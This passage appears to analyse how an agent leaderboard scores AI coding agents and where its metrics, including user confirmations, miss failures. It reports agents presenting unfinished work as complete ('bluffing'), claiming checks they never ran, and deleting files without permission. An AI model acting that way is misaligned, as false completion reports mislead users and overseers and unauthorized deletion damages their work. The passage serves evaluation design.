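- Task completion is how often users confirm that the task is done.
- Praise versus complaint compares users' approving and critical messages.
- Steerability is how often the agent fixes a problem to the user's satisfaction after a correction.
- Bash reliability is how often the agent avoids causing errors in the commands it runs.

The first three record a user's reactions during the work, which contain more information than one vote at the end. The fourth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, combining them into a single score again requires weights, and a user who cares only about finished work should look at task completion separately.

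A user's confirmation doesn't prove that an agent completed a task. Arena reports that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who is misled may confirm that the task is done, and the agent then gets credit for a task it failed.

A newer measure, the Alignment Index, directly counts unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). In 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found agents that deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had never done. Ordinary votes wouldn't reflect such behaviour when the user didn't notice it.

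In July 2026 Arena also added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, which could reveal errors that voters overlook. Another ranking added that month, AutoEvals, uses automatic judges that learn from users' past votes, so it is likely to miss the same errors.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bias in the agent ranking when users leave without giving feedback. Suppose two models each complete 60% of their tasks, and users confirm every success. If disappointed users of the first model always report the failure, but half of the second model's disappointed users leave without reporting it, the second model's success rate will appear to be 75%. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* describes the leaderboard as having "no curated prompts or paid evaluators". Paying people to inspect a random sample of sessions, including those without feedback, would show how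 often confirmed tasks were actually complete and how many failures went unreported.
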